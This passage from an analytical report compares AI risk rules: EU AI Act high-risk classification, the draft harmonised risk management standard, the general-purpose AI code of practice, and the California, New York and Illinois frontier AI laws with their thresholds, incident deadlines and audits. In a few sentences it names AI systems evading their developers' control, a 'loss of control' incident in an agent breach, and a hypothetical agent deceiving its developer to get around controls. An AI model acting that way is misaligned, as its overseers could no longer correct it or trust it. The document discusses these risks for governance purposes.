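A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that safety law already covers, or because its use is on a list. The list includes certain uses in employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services. It also covers software that helps a public authority grant or withdraw welfare benefits, so Designs X and Y, the two fraud tools, would probably both be high-risk. This classification gives the welfare agency a reason to be careful but doesn't help it choose between them.

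Mantelero disliked the fixed list when the European Commission proposed it in 2021. He thought it would be hard to keep up to date, and that companies might avoid the rules by denying that their systems were on it. He preferred a general duty to assess AI, with an open list of uses presumed to be high-risk. One clear advantage of the fixed list is that a hospital can't define "high-risk" for itself under the Act, as it can under ISO/IEC 42005.

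People can still disagree about borderline cases. A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement first. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that turns patients' answers into a standard form for the nurse. One lawyer might call this a narrow procedural task, while another might object that a wrongly recorded symptom could change a patient's place in the queue.

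Schnitzer and colleagues studied the mistakes employees make when classifying systems. Their results don't show how often competent lawyers would disagree. Measuring that would require several law firms to classify the same systems independently.

### Article 9 and the unfinished standard

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them and test the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act doesn't define "acceptable". For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance.

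Mantelero also objected to the word "acceptable". It comes from product safety, where an acceptable risk may be the minimum compatible with using the product. A kettle that can burn someone is acceptable because no useful kettle is perfectly safe. It is much harder to say how much discrimination is the minimum for a useful triage tool. A human rights lawyer would normally ask whether an interference with a right was proportionate.

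The legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests from standards bodies and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider that does not follow the standard has to demonstrate compliance another way, so most will probably follow it.

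The standard for risk management is still a draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), named after the two standards bodies that are developing it. For the triage vendor, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Managers adopt a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The vendor uses it to set criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk that remains.
2. The vendor describes the tool's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, such as nurses who accept every ranking, and works out how harm could occur.
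3. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm and evaluates the risks.
4. It reduces the risks, following a set order of preference among types of measure, and checks whether the measures work.
5. It evaluates the risks that remain, first separately and then together.
6. It collects information once hospitals are using the tool and acts on what it learns.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the tool makes patients who need an interpreter wait 12 minutes longer on average, a vendor that accepts up to 5 extra minutes has to improve it, while a vendor that accepts up to 20 can sell it as it is. If the final text keeps this approach, both vendors could follow the standard and claim the presumption of conformity.

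A regulator could still ask the second vendor what makes 20 minutes an objective criterion. The draft has one annex on the evidence behind such criteria and another on fundamental rights, including how protection of those rights varies. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance but contain no requirements.

The draft settles part of the benchmark by covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It counts environmental damage only where it can affect these. An assessor who wanted to include the tool's electricity use, as the Montréal Declaration suggests, would have to show how it could harm people.

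The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission announced the first harmonised AI standard, on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The other standards were still in development at that time. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, gives 11 November as the end of Germany's public comment period on the risk management draft.

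The missing standards were one reason for the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for systems on the high-risk list, including Article 27, to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also tightened the law by banning more practices, as the law firm Cooley notes. Legislators could ban a practice without waiting for a standard, but they were reluctant to enforce Article 9 before companies had detailed instructions for following it.

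The rush to finish the standards could delay changes requested during consultation. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) said they might skip the final vote on a standard if the first consultation went well. Any comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version. They called this an exceptional and temporary measure. If they use it for the risk management standard, a patients' group that objected to the draft in November could influence only the second edition.

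The presumption of conformity gives these committees' choices legal weight, so the public has a stronger interest in them than in those behind an ordinary ISO standard. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

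### A code of practice between the two designs

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU comes closer to the American approach. The Act requires their providers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms these models could cause. The safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice explains how. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It presents the code as a comparable tool, but the European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard can provide the presumption of conformity.

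The safety chapter fixes part of the scope by requiring every signatory to consider four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each signatory then writes its own framework, much like those developers had already published voluntarily. In it, the signatory defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, but the code doesn't specify what level of ability should put a model in the top tier.

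Suppose two signatories test whether the same model can help someone make biological weapons. One puts a model in its highest tier if it helps a biology student reproduce a known virus, while the other does so only if it helps an expert design a new one. The model could be in the top tier at the first company and a lower tier at the second, even though both follow the code.

The code goes into more detail about who is responsible for managing risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, analyses the commitment that requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report turns the first part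 of the commitment into a detailed checklist, so two companies could end up with very similar committees that apply different thresholds.

### Three American laws

The American laws make company frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025)). New York's RAISE Act and parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the "same core regulatory template" in all three.

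The table compares the statutes as they appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same, from 2028 |
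| What they must assess | Catastrophic risk, including from their own internal use of models | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing it or having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
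| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. New York's law requires the developer to describe its approach "in detail". The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days with a justification. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. The developer sends summaries about internal use to a state agency, every three months by default, and the public doesn't see them.

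The triage vendor would have none of these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only builds applications on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer. The EU's 2024 text set a lower threshold for the most capable general-purpose models, 10²⁵ operations, so a model could be covered in Europe but not in California.

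### Do these laws standardise only disclosure?

The states standardise disclosure but leave thresholds to each company. A developer has to explain how it defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", but no statute sets one. A company can comply with this part of the law by promising little and keeping its promise, but it can face a penalty if it breaks an ambitious one. That gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend weaker frameworks. The effect may be small, because a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

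For values, the conclusion is mostly wrong. All three legislatures define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
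- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This is a common benchmark for severity, and it is far stricter than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people. A framework limited to harm on that scale would leave out much of what the statutes cover.

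The definition counts deaths only when a single incident causes many of them. An autonomous cyberattack on a hospital that killed 60 patients would qualify as a catastrophe, but a chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 200 people in separate incidents would not. Discrimination and breaches of privacy count only if they accompany one of the listed harms. Legislators had reasons to concentrate on sudden disasters, which could bankrupt a company before it paid for the damage. But a developer could comply fully without assessing the harms that HRESIA and the EU's rules for high-risk systems mainly address.

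The statute's definition does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as material, so one company may regard a 1 in 1,000 chance as material and another may not.

Disclosure is less standardised than legislators hoped. California's legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because not all developers were publishing consistent information. But the law lists subjects for developers to report on without providing a common form. Illinois requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to search but doesn't ensure that two companies report the same measurements.

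Reporting deadlines are easier to compare, though only for incidents that qualify. After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the Australian agency, which is longer than any of the three laws would allow, but these laws probably wouldn't have required a report. A loss of control has to cause death or bodily injury to count as a critical safety incident, and the breach caused neither. The breach might have qualified if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

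### What will the Illinois auditors check?

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

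The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks. That section contains the list of ten subjects and requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the developer writes many of the criteria for its own audit. If a developer promises to add safeguards when a model can help an expert design a new virus, the auditor can check whether it tested for that ability and added the safeguards. But the statute gives the auditor no basis for deciding that the developer should have added them earlier, when the model could help a student copy a known virus.

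The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name a specific standard. In finance, where the phrase comes from, auditing standards cover matters such as auditors' independence and how they collect evidence. Financial auditors also have separate accounting rules that determine, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. Without similar rules for frontier AI, two careful auditors could still disagree about whether a test of dangerous abilities was good enough.

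The same section could make the audits more demanding because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer says its model poses little danger, an auditor may have to examine the tests behind that claim. The developer has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but the auditor can at least ask what made it reasonable.

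New York could make frameworks easier to compare without setting any thresholds. The state office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It might, for example, ask each developer to report the abilities it tests for, the thresholds it has chosen and the results in the same format. Readers could then compare two companies' thresholds and ask the more lenient company to explain the difference.
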